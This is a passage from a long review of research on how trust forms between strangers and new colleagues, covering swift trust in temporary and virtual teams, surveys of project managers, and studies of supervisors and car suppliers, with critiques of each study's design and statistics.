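| Mention of a top law firm | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Privacy seal | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Trial lawyers' seal | 0.03 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Perceived quality of the site | – | – | 0.68 |
| Variation explained | 13% | 12% | 56% |

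Neither seal had a statistically significant effect at any point, including on trusting intention. Most students had noticed the seals, since 83 per cent of those who saw one remembered it correctly. But many didn't know what TRUSTe was, and many suspected the site of using the logo for show. Trial lawyers may have been a poor choice of endorser, because the students had slightly less confidence in attorneys than in the website.

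This result only partly supports the 1998 model. As the model implies, students who believed the web was safe trusted this business more, but neither of the seals displayed by the business had any effect. Apparently, a protection has to mean something to the trustor before it can support trust. A single sentence about a leading law firm, which the students heard only once, before the visit, increased trust more than either seal did.

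The effect of that sentence also lasted longer than expected. In their 2000 plan, McKnight and colleagues had predicted that reputation would no longer matter once people had used the site. The 2004 study found no significant drop in the influence of reputation, disposition or belief in the web's safety between the two ratings. Some of these influences shrank only when the researchers added the students' opinion of the site's quality to the analysis. They concluded that people base their trust on first-hand evidence as soon as they have any.

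That conclusion goes further than the design allows. Every student visited the same site, apart from the seals, so differences in perceived quality were differences between students. Students who had trusted the business more before the visit also tended to rate the site more highly afterwards (a correlation of 0.41). Some of the large coefficient for site quality may therefore reflect one favourable attitude measured twice. The researchers would have needed to send some students to a worse site to measure how much a good one contributes.

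The study also did not examine some parts of the model, namely situational normality, unit grouping and illusions of control. Participants gave both ratings in a single session of about 35 minutes, and none had to act on the legal advice. A tenant who did have to act on it might have looked more closely at the seals, or trusted the site less regardless of what it displayed.

### What the model leaves open

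McKnight, Cummings and Chervany showed that ordinary sources of information and habits of thought can produce a good deal of trust before people have any shared history, so high initial trust needs no special explanation such as recklessness or generosity. But the model lists sources that can each raise or lower trust, so it can fit almost any result after the fact. Predicting trust requires knowing how much weight people give each source and when. Robert, Dennis and Hung later estimated weights for two of the sources, disposition and group membership.

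In *The effects of risk on initial trust formation*, Johansen, Selart and Grønhaug (2013) criticized such models because they "explain, but do not predict". They also objected that theorists tend to treat first encounters as low-risk, as though people could always start with something small and raise the stakes later. For example, an employee whose department is being reorganized may have to deal with a consultant he has never met, and his job may depend on the consultant's report.

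In their alternative, what a trustor looks for depends on how much he stands to lose. When little is at stake, he mainly cares whether the consultant is competent and reliable. When his job is at stake, he cares more about whether she is honest and wishes him well. He can't learn much about that from her professional conduct, because she has good reason to behave professionally whatever her intentions are. He learns more if she does something her role doesn't require, such as privately warning him about a problem she could have put in her report. Categories and job titles, which are central to the 1998 model, would then become less useful as the stakes rise.

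Johansen and colleagues tested these ideas in two experiments and reported both positive and null results, so their account isn't an established replacement. They also expected higher risk to lower initial trust, though other theorists are less sure. Johansen (2007), in *Trust in Initial Encounters*, had proposed that risk might either reduce trust or increase it. Weber, Malhotra and Murnighan (2005), in *Normal acts of irrational trust*, argued that people judge each other in self-serving ways and that feelings of dependence drive much of this bias. For example, a manager who has nobody else to send to an important client has a strong motive to decide that the new hire can do the job.

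In experiments by Dunn and Schweitzer, which Huang and Guo review, emotions with an unrelated cause changed how much people trusted someone unfamiliar but not how much they trusted someone they knew well. Anger and gratitude, which concern other people's actions, had more effect than pride and guilt. The 1998 model is mainly about how people think, and it doesn't cover effects like these, such as a manager trusting a new hire less because another driver cut her off on the way to work.

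## Temporary groups and virtual teams that trust at once

Swift trust is trust that members of a temporary group give each other immediately so that work can begin. In *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups*, Meyerson, Weick and colleagues (1996) used the idea to explain how film crews and similar groups manage without a shared history. They drew on Goodman and Goodman's 1976 work on temporary systems to describe settings where people must judge each other quickly, using whatever information they have.

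Suppose that on the first morning of a shoot, a camera operator has to stand under a heavy lamp that a stranger has just hung. The director wants the first shot before lunch, and the crew will break up in a few weeks, so she has little time to rely on him for something small first and work up to the lamp, as she would under an incremental-trust model.

Her trust could come from the sources in the 1998 model, such as her disposition and how she categorizes the rigger. Meyerson and colleagues gave more weight to how the group organizes its work.

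### What stands in for personal knowledge

According to Meyerson and colleagues, people in a temporary group deal with one another "more as roles than as individuals". A camera operator who knows nothing about a particular rigger still knows what riggers do and what they check before they leave a lamp, which makes him fairly predictable. Meyerson and colleagues proposed that trust develops faster when people deal with each other through their roles than personally, and that inconsistent behaviour or blurred roles reduce it. For example, if a runner has moved the lamp since the rigger left, the operator no longer knows whose work she is relying on.

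A role can do this only if it means much the same thing from one job to the next. *Gaffers, Gofers, and Grips*, a study of film projects, disputes the common view that temporary organizations are unstable. Crews negotiate the details of their roles on each set, but the roles carry over between projects. So although the operator and the rigger are strangers, both have worked within the same system for years. He hasn't earned her trust himself, but she has good evidence about people who do his job.

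Meyerson and colleagues also expected trust to develop faster when a group draws its members from a small labour pool, because people there are more vulnerable to each other. If only forty riggers work in a city and the producers all talk to each other, a careless rigger will soon struggle to find work. Riggers therefore have something to lose, which is a calculative reason to trust them.

A deadline leaves no time to collect evidence about individuals. Meyerson and colleagues thought that people then fall back on general predispositions and familiar categories, which could lead them to mistrust as easily as to trust. A deadline may also encourage trust directly, because everyone on the crew looks bad if the shoot overruns.

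Meyerson and colleagues also briefly considered the contractor, the person who assembles the group. If the operator trusts the producer's judgement, and the producer chose the rigger, she has a reason to trust the rigger as well. The producer may have watched dozens of riggers at work and so have knowledge that the operator lacks. But she has this reason only if the producer had a choice of riggers. The producer may have hired the only one available that morning, without the operator knowing.

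### Trust kept up by work

Meyerson and colleagues wrote that swift trust is "less about relating than doing". They argued that members of a temporary group often act as if they already trusted each other, and that this can create real trust. For example, on a film set, an operator walks under a lamp without asking to see the safety cable. The rigger notices that she is relying on him and takes more care. Other people on the set see that she is at ease and relax too.

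People also learn whether they can trust each other by working together. By mid-morning the operator has seen the rigger hang three more lamps properly, and her trust has begun to rest on what she has seen him do. Some later researchers have therefore advised managers to give everyone a meaningful task early, so that members can see each other perform. *Swift trust theory*, an encyclopedia article, likewise describes a group that assumes trust at first, then verifies and adjusts it. Purely swift trust might last only a few hours on a busy set before knowledge-based trust starts to replace it.

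Acting as if trust were in place doesn't always produce good behaviour. In Cox and Deck's version of the investment game, most of the strangers trusted with money kept all of it. The rigger on a film crew has stronger reasons to behave well than they did, since he has to face the operator again later that day and wants to work on the next film. The self-fulfilling effect of trust may depend heavily on reasons like these.

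### Teams that never meet

Virtual teams are a harder case because their members can't watch each other work. *Is Anybody Out There?* (Jarvenpaa, Knoll and Leidner, 1998) followed 75 teams for eight weeks. Each team had four to six members who lived in different countries. The teams did two weeks of trust-building exercises, which significantly affected how members rated each other's ability, integrity and benevolence.

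Early in the work, members' view of their teammates' integrity was the strongest predictor of trust in the team, and their view of their teammates' benevolence was the weakest. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman had predicted much the same. The effect of perceived ability shrank as the weeks passed, but the effect of a member's own propensity to trust stayed the same throughout. This suggests that propensity does more than make up for missing evidence, because otherwise its effect should have faded as members got to know each other.

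Members reported their trust after two weeks of exercises that had already changed their opinions of one another, so their answers don't measure initial trust. The study is better evidence that people who have never met in person can come to trust each other within a couple of weeks than that they trust each other from the start.

Jarvenpaa and colleagues then read the e-mails of six teams, the three with the highest trust and the three with the lowest. The high-trust teams used strategies that the low-trust teams rarely or never used, and the researchers took these as a sign of swift trust. But comparing the two extremes can't establish whether the trust or the strategies came first. Someone who trusts her teammates may send a half-finished draft because she doesn't expect them to mock it, and the draft may lead them to trust her. With only three teams at each end, some of the differences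 could also be due to chance.

In *Communication and Trust in Global Virtual Teams*, Jarvenpaa and Leidner (1999) used descriptive case studies to examine how global virtual teams create and maintain trust. The members had to finish a joint project across distances and cultures, and could realistically communicate only by computer. Jarvenpaa and Leidner concluded that these teams may experience a form of swift trust, but it appears "very fragile and temporal".

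This fragility fits the idea that swift trust depends on continued action. Everyone on the set can see when a rigger stops working and can ask why. But when a teammate in another country doesn't answer an e-mail for three days, the others can't tell whether she is ill, busy, offline or leaving the work to them. Without regular messages, team members lose their main source of new evidence and are left with the assumptions they began with. Case studies can show that trust sometimes breaks down this way, but they aren't designed to measure how often.

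### Whether early trust helps a team

Fragile trust might still be useful if it gets a team started. *Toward Contextualized Theories of Trust*, which reports two studies of global virtual teams, questions the common assumption that trust is always beneficial. Early in a team's life, members with stronger trusting beliefs had more trust in the team and saw it as more cohesive. Later, trust changed how communication within the team related to members' perceptions of the team. For example, a blunt message might seem efficient to someone who trusts the team and hostile to someone who doesn't.

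This study measured perceived cohesiveness, and a team can feel close while doing poor work. Crisp and Jarvenpaa (2013), in *Swift trust in global virtual teams*, found a positive link between trust and team performance. They separated trusting beliefs from normative actions, which are the things members do to set shared expectations and hold each other to them. They also examined normative actions as a mediator, a step through which early trust might affect performance.

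Two teams of five might both start out confident, but only one agrees that everyone will post a draft by Thursday and that the others will chase anyone who doesn't. If early trust works through normative actions such as this agreement, confidence should help that team much more, because confidence alone doesn't produce drafts. Confidence may even make the agreement possible, since people who suspect each other could take a proposal to check everyone's work as an accusation.

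Because the design was quasi-experimental, it can't rule out another explanation. Conscientious people may trust each other quickly, agree on rules quickly and also do good work, in which case the trust and the rules need not have caused the performance. Thursday's check is also a control, so a member who relies on it is not relying only on her teammates.

Jonathan Miles went further in a doctoral dissertation, proposing that high early trust can make teams lag behind those that build trust more slowly. This could happen, for example, if confident members skip checks that would have caught an early mistake. In Crisp and Jarvenpaa's terms, such a team would have trusting beliefs without normative actions.

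### A survey that ranks the sources of swift trust

By 2020 researchers had proposed many sources of swift trust, but they usually tested two or three at a time. Kroeger, Racko and Burchell (2021), in *How to create trust quickly*, compared seven in one survey. In 2014 they recruited 172 project managers, mostly through a professional association, and asked them about the last project they had completed. The managers rated how much they had trusted their teammates early in that project, and then rated statements about each possible source.

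Average trust was high, at 5.53 out of 7 for benevolence, 5.42 for ability and 5.09 for integrity. The table shows the managers' average agreement with the statements about each source, and how strongly each source predicted the three kinds of trust with the other sources held constant. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Proposed source | Average agreement (1–7) | Benevolence | Ability | Integrity |
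|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear roles | 5.13 | 0.24* | 0.50* | 0.45* |
| Expecting to work together again | 5.21 | 0.43* | 0.29* | 0.31* |
| Reputation | 4.68 | 0.11 | 0.16* | 0.05 |
| Qualifications and professional memberships | 2.96 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Disposition to trust | 4.92 | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| Putting teammates on the spot | 3.06 | −0.19* | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Acting as if trust were in place | 5.30 | 0.07 | 0.06 | −0.01 |

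Clear roles and the prospect of working together again were the only sources that predicted all three kinds of trust. Kroeger and colleagues concluded that swift trust depends mainly on how the contractor or coordinator puts the team together before it meets. They therefore advise recruiting from networks whose members are likely to meet again and telling everyone in advance who does what. They also concluded that early action by team members makes little difference, contrary to what Meyerson and colleagues had suggested.

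The wording of the questions makes both conclusions less secure. To measure early trust, Kroeger and colleagues asked whether teammates had kept their promises, acted consistently with their words and succeeded at what they tried. A manager can answer these questions only after watching people work for a while. The averages above 5 are therefore mostly evidence of trust that teammates had earned quickly, and provide little evidence about trust at the very start.

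The survey did include a statement that describes unearned trust almost exactly: "I just went in trusting them until I had better evidence." Kroeger and colleagues used it to measure "as if" behaviour. Managers agreed with it strongly (5.30 on average), but their answers were almost unrelated to how much they said they had trusted their teammates. Kroeger and colleagues took this as evidence against a self-fulfilling prophecy. It could also mean that trusting people on arrival is different from thinking well of them after a few weeks, as Robert, Dennis and Hung argued when they separated swift trust from knowledge-based trust. Responses to a single statement aren't enough to tell which interpretation is right.

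The weak result for reputation and qualifications may also come from the wording. These statements began "I knew whether or not I could trust them because" and then gave a reason, such as having heard people speak about them. A manager who had heard that a teammate was unreliable should agree just as strongly as one who had heard the teammate was excellent. Strong agreement shows that a manager used reputation, but not whether it raised or lowered her trust, so reputation could matter a great deal and still hardly predict the level of trust.

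The measure of whether managers expected to work together again has a different problem. They answered after the project had ended, based on what they thought likely by then. A manager whose teammates had turned out to be honest and capable would be keener to work with them again and might well arrange it. One of the two statements was about whether the manager would like to. Kroeger and colleagues got almost the same result when they reran the analysis without it, but answers to the remaining statement could still reflect how well the project had gone.

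Disposition to trust correlated with all three kinds of trust, at between 0.26 and 0.32, but the relationship disappeared when the analysis held the other sources constant. Kroeger and colleagues inferred that the team's composition had produced the apparent effect. But trusting people may also be more likely to believe that everyone knows their job and that the team will work together again. If disposition affects trust through those beliefs, holding them constant hides its effect. The virtual team study makes this more plausible because it found a lasting effect of propensity to trust.

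Managers who regularly put teammates on the spot reported less trust in their benevolence. The small tests in the 1998 model, which tend to increase trust, are gentler. Harsher tests may sour a relationship, or managers may use them mainly on people they already doubt. (The paper's text reports a positive link between this tactic and trust in ability, whereas its table of results shows no significant link.)

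The survey supports the importance of clear roles better than it supports the rest of the ranking. Clear roles predicted trust in ability more strongly than any other source did, and Meyerson and colleagues had expected roles to matter for the reasons the lamp example illustrates. The managers were relying on memory, though, and someone who enjoyed a project may remember it as better organized than it was.

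### What people want to know about a new partner

Capiola, Fox and colleagues, in *Is This Even Relevant?* (2023), avoided the problem of memory by asking people about a partner they had not yet met. Fifty online participants imagined monitoring security at a public venue with a stranger whom the management had just assigned as their partner. They considered 36 pairs of facts about the partner, such as "is reliable" and "is not reliable", treating each fact as the only thing they knew. They said whether each fact was relevant and, if it was, rated how likely they would be to rely on the partner, from 1 to 7.

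Reliability was the most relevant. All but two participants considered both versions relevant, and they rated their likelihood of relying on a reliable partner at 6.24 and on an unreliable one at 1.61. Asking people whether they would rely on someone described as reliable is close to circular, as Capiola and colleagues partly acknowledged. The result for sound judgement (6.09 against 2.00) is less circular and fits the finding that integrity matters early.

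Benevolence mattered more here than in the virtual teams. Participants rated a partner known to have teammates' backs 6.03, and one known not to 2.07. Perhaps people care about benevolence from the start but rarely have good evidence of it in a new team. Here, participants were given that evidence about the imaginary partner.

A partner's claim to be an expert had no significant effect. Only eight of the 50 participants considered both versions relevant, and they rated a partner who claimed expertise 5.06 and one who didn't 4.27. Actual experience, however, raised the rating from 3.18 to 6.03. Participants had learned about that experience from the venue's management, and a contractor provides roughly the same kind of third-party assurance. An operator learns little when a rigger says he is very good at his job, but may learn a lot when a producer says so.

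The participants had nothing to lose, however. Capiola and colleagues also did not test roles, so their experiment can't show whether knowing a partner's role would matter more or less than knowing that he has sound judgement.

### Trusting someone or having no choice

The camera operator might stand under the lamp because she trusts the rigger or because she would lose the job if she refused, and her behaviour would be the same either way. When Meyerson and colleagues wrote that people act as if trust were in place, they allowed that it might not be. They also called swift trust a pragmatic strategy for dealing with uncertainty, and a person can follow a strategy without believing much about the people involved. Kroeger and colleagues cite a similar complaint by Donald Ferrin and colleagues that experiments often treat cooperation as trust, even though either can occur without the other.

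People who need to rely on someone can also come to believe that he is trustworthy, through the self-serving judgements that Weber, Malhotra and Murnighan described. The operator may at first rely on the rigger only because she has no choice, then persuade herself within hours that he looks competent. She would then meet the definition of trust, but her belief would be poor evidence that he is competent.

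In their 1996 chapter, Meyerson and colleagues expected swift trust to be most likely when group members depend on each other moderately, and less likely when they depend on each other very little or very much. This proposition helps to distinguish swift trust from cooperation out of necessity, which should be strongest where people need each other most. It implies that members of a highly interdependent group may work together closely while trusting each other less.

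A direct test would offer people an alternative to relying on the other person. For example, a producer could offer the operator a free inspection of the lamp by a second rigger, without the first rigger finding out. If she had gone ahead only because she had to, she should accept at once. If she declines, she probably trusts him, although she may just want to save time.

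## An experiment that measured trust before and after behaviour was seen

Robert, Dennis and Hung asked people about imaginary teammates, as Capiola and colleagues did, but they measured trust twice, once before participants had seen any of the teammates' behaviour and once after.

The researchers expected the basis of trust to change between the two measurements. At first, people would rely on their own disposition to trust and on the group they put a teammate in, as in the theory of swift trust. After seeing what the teammate did, they would rely on the teammate's ability, integrity and benevolence, though the first judgement would still influence the second.

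### Tom, Peter and Jane

The participants were 203 business undergraduates at a large American state university, who each spent about 45 minutes at a computer. They first took a supposed test of perception, looking at eight optical illusions by M. C. Escher and reporting which image they saw first. Whatever they answered, the computer told them they were "grounding-oriented", meaning that they took in the whole before the details. "Figural-oriented" people supposedly did the reverse.

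The participants then answered two sets of questions. One measured disposition to trust by asking whether most people are honest and do what they say they will do. The other measured in-group bias by asking whether grounding-oriented people are more trustworthy, more honest and better at their tasks.

Participants next read about three management students, Tom, Peter and Jane, who had two weeks to build a website for 5 per cent of their grade. Tom was grounding-oriented, as the participant supposedly was, and the other two were figural-oriented. In one version of the story the team met in person, and in the other it used only e-mail. Participants rated the project's risk and their trust in each student. To measure trusting intention, for example, they rated how comfortable they would be giving Tom complete responsibility for the project.

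They then read what the team members said to each other over the two weeks. Robert and colleagues had given each character one strength. Jane, who was meant to show integrity, admits that the project isn't a priority for her but writes the text she promised, though not very well. Peter, who was meant to show ability, says the web pages will be up that night, admits the next day that he hasn't started, and eventually produces pages that load perfectly. Tom, who was meant to show benevolence, forgets to send some links and struggles with the database, but he offers to finish it the night before the deadline so that nobody gets a lower grade.

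Participants rated the ability, integrity and benevolence of all three. They then imagined joining the team for a second website and rated risk and trust again.

### The basis of trust changes

The table shows the standardized effects.

| | Before reading the transcript | After reading it |
|---|---|---|
| **Effects on trusting belief** | | |
| Disposition to trust | 0.317 | 0.034 |
| In-group bias | 0.132 | 0.025 |
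| Perceived ability | – | 0.422 |
| Perceived integrity | – | 0.298 |
| Perceived benevolence | – | 0.138 |
| **Effects on trusting intention** | | |
| Trusting belief compared with perceived risk | 0.372 | 0.555 |
| Trusting intention before the transcript | – | 0.217 |

These effects are in standard deviations, like the coefficients in the study of website seals. If trust ratings typically differed from the average by about one point, the effect of disposition before the transcript was roughly a third of a point. The effects measure differences between ratings, so they would be the same if every participant had trusted every teammate two points more.

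Before participants saw the transcript, their disposition to trust affected trusting belief more than in-group bias did. Together the two accounted for only about an eighth of the variation in trusting belief, judging by their effects and correlations. Robert and colleagues also expected roles, rules and recommendations from third parties to contribute to swift trust, but did not test these.

The in-group result is less secure than it looks. Each participant rated three teammates, and Robert and colleagues analysed the ratings as 609 separate cases. But each participant has only one disposition and one level of in-group bias, and the teammates were almost identical on paper at that stage, so a participant's three ratings were probably similar. In the worst case, the analysis had only 203 independent cases, and an effect of 0.132 would be on the borderline of statistical significance. The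 effect of disposition would still be clear. Checking whether participants trusted Tom more than Peter and Jane would have tested in-group bias more directly, but the paper doesn't report this.

After participants had seen the transcript, neither their disposition to trust nor in-group bias had a significant direct effect on trust, and perceived ability had the largest. Robert and colleagues had predicted this shift from swift trust to knowledge-based trust, but several features of the experiment's design may have exaggerated it.

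The plain correlation between disposition and trusting belief fell from 0.33 to 0.14 after participants saw the transcript. The transcript made the teammates differ sharply from each other, which probably spread out the trust ratings. Disposition could then explain a smaller share of the variation even if it added as many points to each rating as before. But the ratings would have had to become more than twice as spread out to explain the whole fall, so the effect of disposition probably weakened too.

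The order of the questions may also partly explain this result. Participants answered questions about their disposition shortly before they first rated their trust, and questions about each teammate's ability, integrity and benevolence shortly before they rated it again. Each time, they had just been thinking about the factors that turned out to predict their trust. This can't be the whole explanation, because they also answered the in-group questions a second time and those answers no longer predicted trust.

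One question about trusting belief was poorly worded for both stages. It asked participants whether, given a teammate's "track record", they saw any reason to doubt his or her competence. At the first stage the teammates had no track record, but participants seem to have answered much as they did the other two questions about trusting belief, perhaps by giving their general impression. At the second stage the question closely resembled one about perceived ability, which asked how confident they were in the teammate's skills. Some of the large effect of ability may therefore come from asking nearly the same thing twice.

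Disposition also still influenced trust indirectly, because more trusting participants thought slightly better of the teammates' ability, integrity and benevolence. This indirect effect was about 0.08, more than twice the direct effect.

Colquitt, Scott and LePine, in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity*, combined results from earlier studies, mostly of trust in leaders and coworkers, and found that disposition had a larger remaining effect on trust. The effect was 0.12 with perceived ability, benevolence and integrity held constant. They suggested that people often trust more than the evidence of trustworthiness supports, and that disposition may account for the difference. So a manager's general view of people probably still matters a little after she has seen a new employee at work.

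A few pages of dialogue were enough to change the basis of people's trust. But participants read two weeks of promises and excuses at once, whereas a real colleague would see only some of them, mixed in with other work. The experiment also measured trust only twice, so it can't show how much behaviour people need to see before that change happens. *Getting to Know You*, a field study by Van der Werff and Buckley, came closer to real conditions. At four points, it measured how willing new employees were to rely on coworkers and confide in them.

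### From belief to willingness

Participants' willingness to depend on a teammate was much more closely related to their beliefs about that teammate after they saw the transcript. The correlation between trusting belief and trusting intention rose from 0.41 to 0.72. Perhaps people are more willing to act on an opinion when they have seen some evidence for it.

Robert and colleagues reported the same change as a rise in the share of variation in trusting intention that their model explained, from 15.9 to 56.0 per cent. The second figure looks like a slip. With two standardized predictors whose correlation is r, the share explained is

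0.555² + 0.217² + 2 × 0.555 × 0.217 × r = 0.355 + 0.241r.

This reaches 0.56 only if r is 0.85. Participants' willingness before the transcript would then have to predict how they later weighed belief against risk better than belief and willingness predicted each other when measured at the same time. But the effects on trusting belief add up to 56 per cent, so the figure is probably for belief. For intention, about 40 per cent is more plausible, which is still more than twice the earlier share.

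Robert and colleagues took the increase as a sign that knowledge-based trust is stronger and can lead to more trusting behaviour. But the share explained measures how predictable participants' willingness was, not how high it was. A participant who thought Peter was hopeless and refused to depend on him would fit the model as well as one who admired him and gave him the whole project.

The results also give little support to the idea that people weigh trust against risk. Robert and colleagues followed Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in predicting willingness from the difference between trusting belief and perceived risk. Yet perceived risk barely correlated with willingness before (−0.07) or after (−0.06) the transcript. Participants who read the e-mail version considered the project riskier, although the teammates' words were identical in both versions, but after the transcript they were just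 as willing as the others to depend on the teammates. The participants' own grades were not at stake, which may be why the risk made so little difference.

### What remains of the first impression

Suppose two participants have the same opinion of Peter after reading the transcript and see the same risk in the second project, but one was more willing to depend on him beforehand by one standard deviation. Their willingness still differs by 0.217 standard deviations afterwards. The first judgement still had an effect, but less than half that of the participants' current beliefs and sense of risk.

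Robert and colleagues attributed this to people's tendency to notice evidence that confirms their first judgement and discount the rest. That explanation doesn't fit the analysis very well. A participant who made excuses for Peter's lateness should have rated his integrity higher, which would have raised their trusting belief. But the analysis holds trusting belief constant, so the 0.217 effect remains after any such bias in belief is accounted for.

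Anchoring is a better candidate, and Robert and colleagues mentioned it too. A participant who had given Peter a high rating earlier in the session might lower it only part of the way. The effect could also come from a general habit of readily handing responsibility to anyone, like the shop manager in the earlier example who gives every temp the keys to the stockroom. The disposition questions covered only whether most people are honest and reliable, so they would not have measured this habit. A participant who had it would be more willing than others to depend on Peter both times, even if the first impression had no effect.

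The false perception test could have separated these explanations. If Robert and colleagues had told a random half of the participants that they were figural-oriented, some would have started out biased towards Tom and others towards Peter and Jane. Any difference that remained after the transcript would have to come from the label. Instead, everyone received the same label, and Tom was always the teammate who shared it.

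A later experiment with stories about virtual teams gives more direct evidence that expectations affect what people see. Dennis, Robert and colleagues (2012), in *Trust Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, varied whether teammates kept or broke their commitments and whether participants completed a formal evaluation of them. The evaluation made the teammates' behaviour more noticeable but, to the researchers' surprise, weakened the effect of that behaviour on trust. The researchers thought it might have made participants more sympathetic and more aware of the circumstances.

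The evaluation also made participants more likely to see the behaviour that their disposition to trust led them to expect, rather than what their teammates had done. Disposition can therefore affect trust by changing how people interpret the evidence, even where its direct effect is close to zero. If this also happens at work, an appraisal form won't necessarily lead managers to judge new employees more by their conduct.

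### How high the trust was

Robert and colleagues wanted to reconcile theories that trust develops gradually with the high initial trust that others had reported in new teams. But they didn't publish the average level of trust at either stage, so their experiment provides no evidence that initial trust was high.

Robert and colleagues gave averages only for perceived risk, which rose from 2.69 to 3.75 among participants who read about face-to-face meetings and from 3.43 to 4.17 among those who read about e-mails. Participants had just watched a team almost miss its deadline, which may have made the second project seem riskier. But the researchers had also changed the stakes. The second project counted for 15 per cent of the participant's own grade and only 5 per cent of each teammate's, so the teammates had less reason to work hard and the participant had more to lose if they didn't.

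Average trust ratings would have been hard to compare for the same reason. The standardized effects don't show whether trust in Tom, Peter and Jane started high and fell sharply when they let each other down, or started near the middle of the scale and stayed there.

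## Supervisors and subordinates in three companies

*Trust in Leadership* (Ferrin and Dirks, 2002), a meta-analysis, or statistical summary of earlier studies, found almost no correlation between how long employees had worked with their leader and how much they trusted that leader. The correlation was −0.01, both before and after correcting for unreliable questionnaires. If trust between bosses and employees started low and grew with experience, people who had worked together for years should trust each other more than people who had worked together for weeks.

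The meta-analysis covered 106 samples, but only five, with 1,255 people, reported how long the relationship had lasted. The estimated correlation between length and trust is still fairly precise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.04. Even a correlation of 0.04 would mean that length accounted for less than a fifth of 1 per cent of the variation in trust. Trust had a correlation of 0.65 with employees' sense that leaders treated them with respect when making decisions. Most of the studies measured everything at one time, though, so some employees may have given a boss they liked high marks on every question.

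Ferrin and Dirks had formally predicted that trust would be higher in longer relationships, but they had doubts. Familiarity might increase trust, but an employee might also gradually discover that a leader doesn't deserve it.

A correlation of zero also does not show how high trust was. Ferrin and Dirks left out studies of leaders' trust in their subordinates, so their result is only indirect evidence about the manager who hands a client to a new hire.

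### How an average of zero can hide change

Suppose twenty employees each have a different boss, and all of them start by rating their trust at 5 out of 7. Over two years, ten bosses turn out well and their ratings rise to 6, while the other ten disappoint and fall to 4. The average is still 5, so trust has no correlation with the length of the relationship, even though all twenty employees have changed their minds. The ratings have spread out, which a correlation with length doesn't measure.

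The rises and falls would probably have to occur within the same organizations. If trust had mostly risen with time in some of the five samples and fallen in others, their correlations should have differed, but Ferrin and Dirks detected no difference among them. With only five samples, the test could have missed modest differences.

Departures can also affect the correlation between trust and the length of a relationship. In the same meta-analysis, employees who trusted their leaders less were more likely to intend to quit (a correlation of −0.40). Suppose nobody's trust ever changes, and ten employees rate their trust in their boss at 6 and ten at 4. If five of the second group leave, the average rises from 5 to 5.33. Long relationships then show more trust than new ones, although nobody's trust has grown. Such departures should push the correlation above zero. Since it was zero, either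 they were too rare to matter or something offset them, such as a slight decline in trust among those who stayed.

Trust might also rise quickly in the first few weeks and then level off. A survey in which most people have known their boss for years would include hardly anyone still in those first weeks.

### The same level of trust on different grounds

Robert, Dennis and Hung's experiment raised another possibility, that the basis of trust changes even if its level doesn't. Levin, Whitener and Cross (2006), in *Perceived Trustworthiness of Knowledge Sources*, looked for such a change in real working relationships. They surveyed employees in three companies, asking each about a supervisor or subordinate they had gone to for advice.

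The length of the relationship didn't predict how trustworthy the employees rated the other person. In that respect the survey agrees with the meta-analysis.

Levin and colleagues compared three possible grounds for these ratings. Being of the same gender mattered in newer relationships, the other person's trustworthy behaviour in relationships of intermediate length, and a shared perspective on the work in older ones.

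The order makes sense because people can learn these things at different speeds. An employee sees at once whether her new supervisor is a woman. She needs a few months to learn whether the supervisor keeps promises and passes on bad news, and perhaps years to learn whether the two of them would make the same choice when a deadline conflicts with the quality of the work. She could rate the supervisor at 6 each time, for different reasons.

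Gender is a crude basis for trust, and a newcomer may also remind people of a particular person they have known. *The Influence of Experiential Grounding on Attributions of Initial Trustworthiness at Work* (Roussin, 2008) gives the example of a woman who meets a new colleague telling jokes in the break room. He reminds her of a former coworker she got on badly with, so she trusts him less, although she generally trusts people. Roussin tested this idea with three hypothetical scenarios. People whose relevant past experience was good considered a new coworker more trustworthy, and this experience accounted for nearly a third of the variation that the analysis explained. The 1998 model leaves out this source of trust. If it is as important at work as in the scenarios, an employee's trust in a new boss may depend partly on their experience with the previous one.

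The survey by Levin and colleagues is less suited to measuring how high trust is at the start. People rarely ask for advice from someone they consider dishonest or incompetent, so the choice of respondents probably raised the average. That choice also meant that nobody rated a complete stranger.

The employees were also relying on memory, like the project managers in the survey of swift trust. Levin and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so they compared new relationships with other people's old ones and didn't observe any employee's grounds for trust change over time.

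Selection could produce part of the pattern. If employees stop consulting people who let them down, nearly everyone they still consult after many years will have behaved well. Behaviour would then vary too little among long-standing advisers to predict trust well, even if trust still depended on it.

### Car buyers and their suppliers

Gulati and Sytch (2008), in *Does Familiarity Breed Trust?*, studied trust between companies and also expected it to grow with time. They surveyed buyers responsible for particular car components at Ford and Chrysler, and asked about two of the largest suppliers of each component. After dropping incomplete answers and parts made in-house, they had data on 143 relationships. On average, the buyers rated their trust in the suppliers at 4.90 out of 7.

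Gulati and Sytch measured how long the two companies had done business, how long the supplier had provided that component, and how long the buyer had dealt with the supplier's current sales representative. None of these predicted trust, and all three estimates were slightly negative.

This is not very surprising for the companies' shared history. Only nine of the relationships were less than five years old, and a ten-year relationship was among the youngest fifth. By then, a carmaker has probably learned most of what it will learn about a supplier. The personal contacts were much newer, typically about two years old, so they are a better test of what happens early on.

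The personal contacts also provide a real example of an average near zero that hides opposite trends. Gulati and Sytch scored how similar each supplier was to the carmaker in traits such as formality, bureaucracy and flexibility. For a supplier of average similarity, longer contact made almost no difference to trust. Their coefficients imply that longer contact went with higher trust when the supplier was one standard deviation more similar than average, and with lower trust when it was one standard deviation less similar. People from similar companies may find it easier to understand each other's conduct, and so get more reassurance from the same number of meetings.

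This differs from the result for gender in the three companies, where similarity mattered most at the beginning. However, a shared gender is visible at once and people can use it in place of evidence, whereas similar procedures may help them interpret evidence as it arrives.

Having found no steady rise, Gulati and Sytch considered whether trust might start to grow only after a period of testing. They used a regression line that can bend at one point:

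trust = b₀ + b₁ ln(t) + b₂ ln(t/T)·d + other factors.

Here t is the number of months the buyer and representative have dealt with each other, T is the month in which the line bends, and d is 0 before that month and 1 after it. The slope is b₁ before the bend and b₁ + b₂ after it.

The best fit had the bend at 25 months, with b₁ = −0.431 and b₂ = 0.766. Gulati and Sytch concluded that hardly any trust forms during an early period of ambivalence, but that after about two years there is a strong positive link between contact and trust. However, b₂ is the change in slope at the bend, so the slope afterwards is 0.766 − 0.431 = 0.335, which is less steep than the fall before it. The table shows the trust these figures imply, compared with a pair who have dealt with each other for six months.

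| Length of contact | Difference in trust, in points on the 7-point scale |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 |
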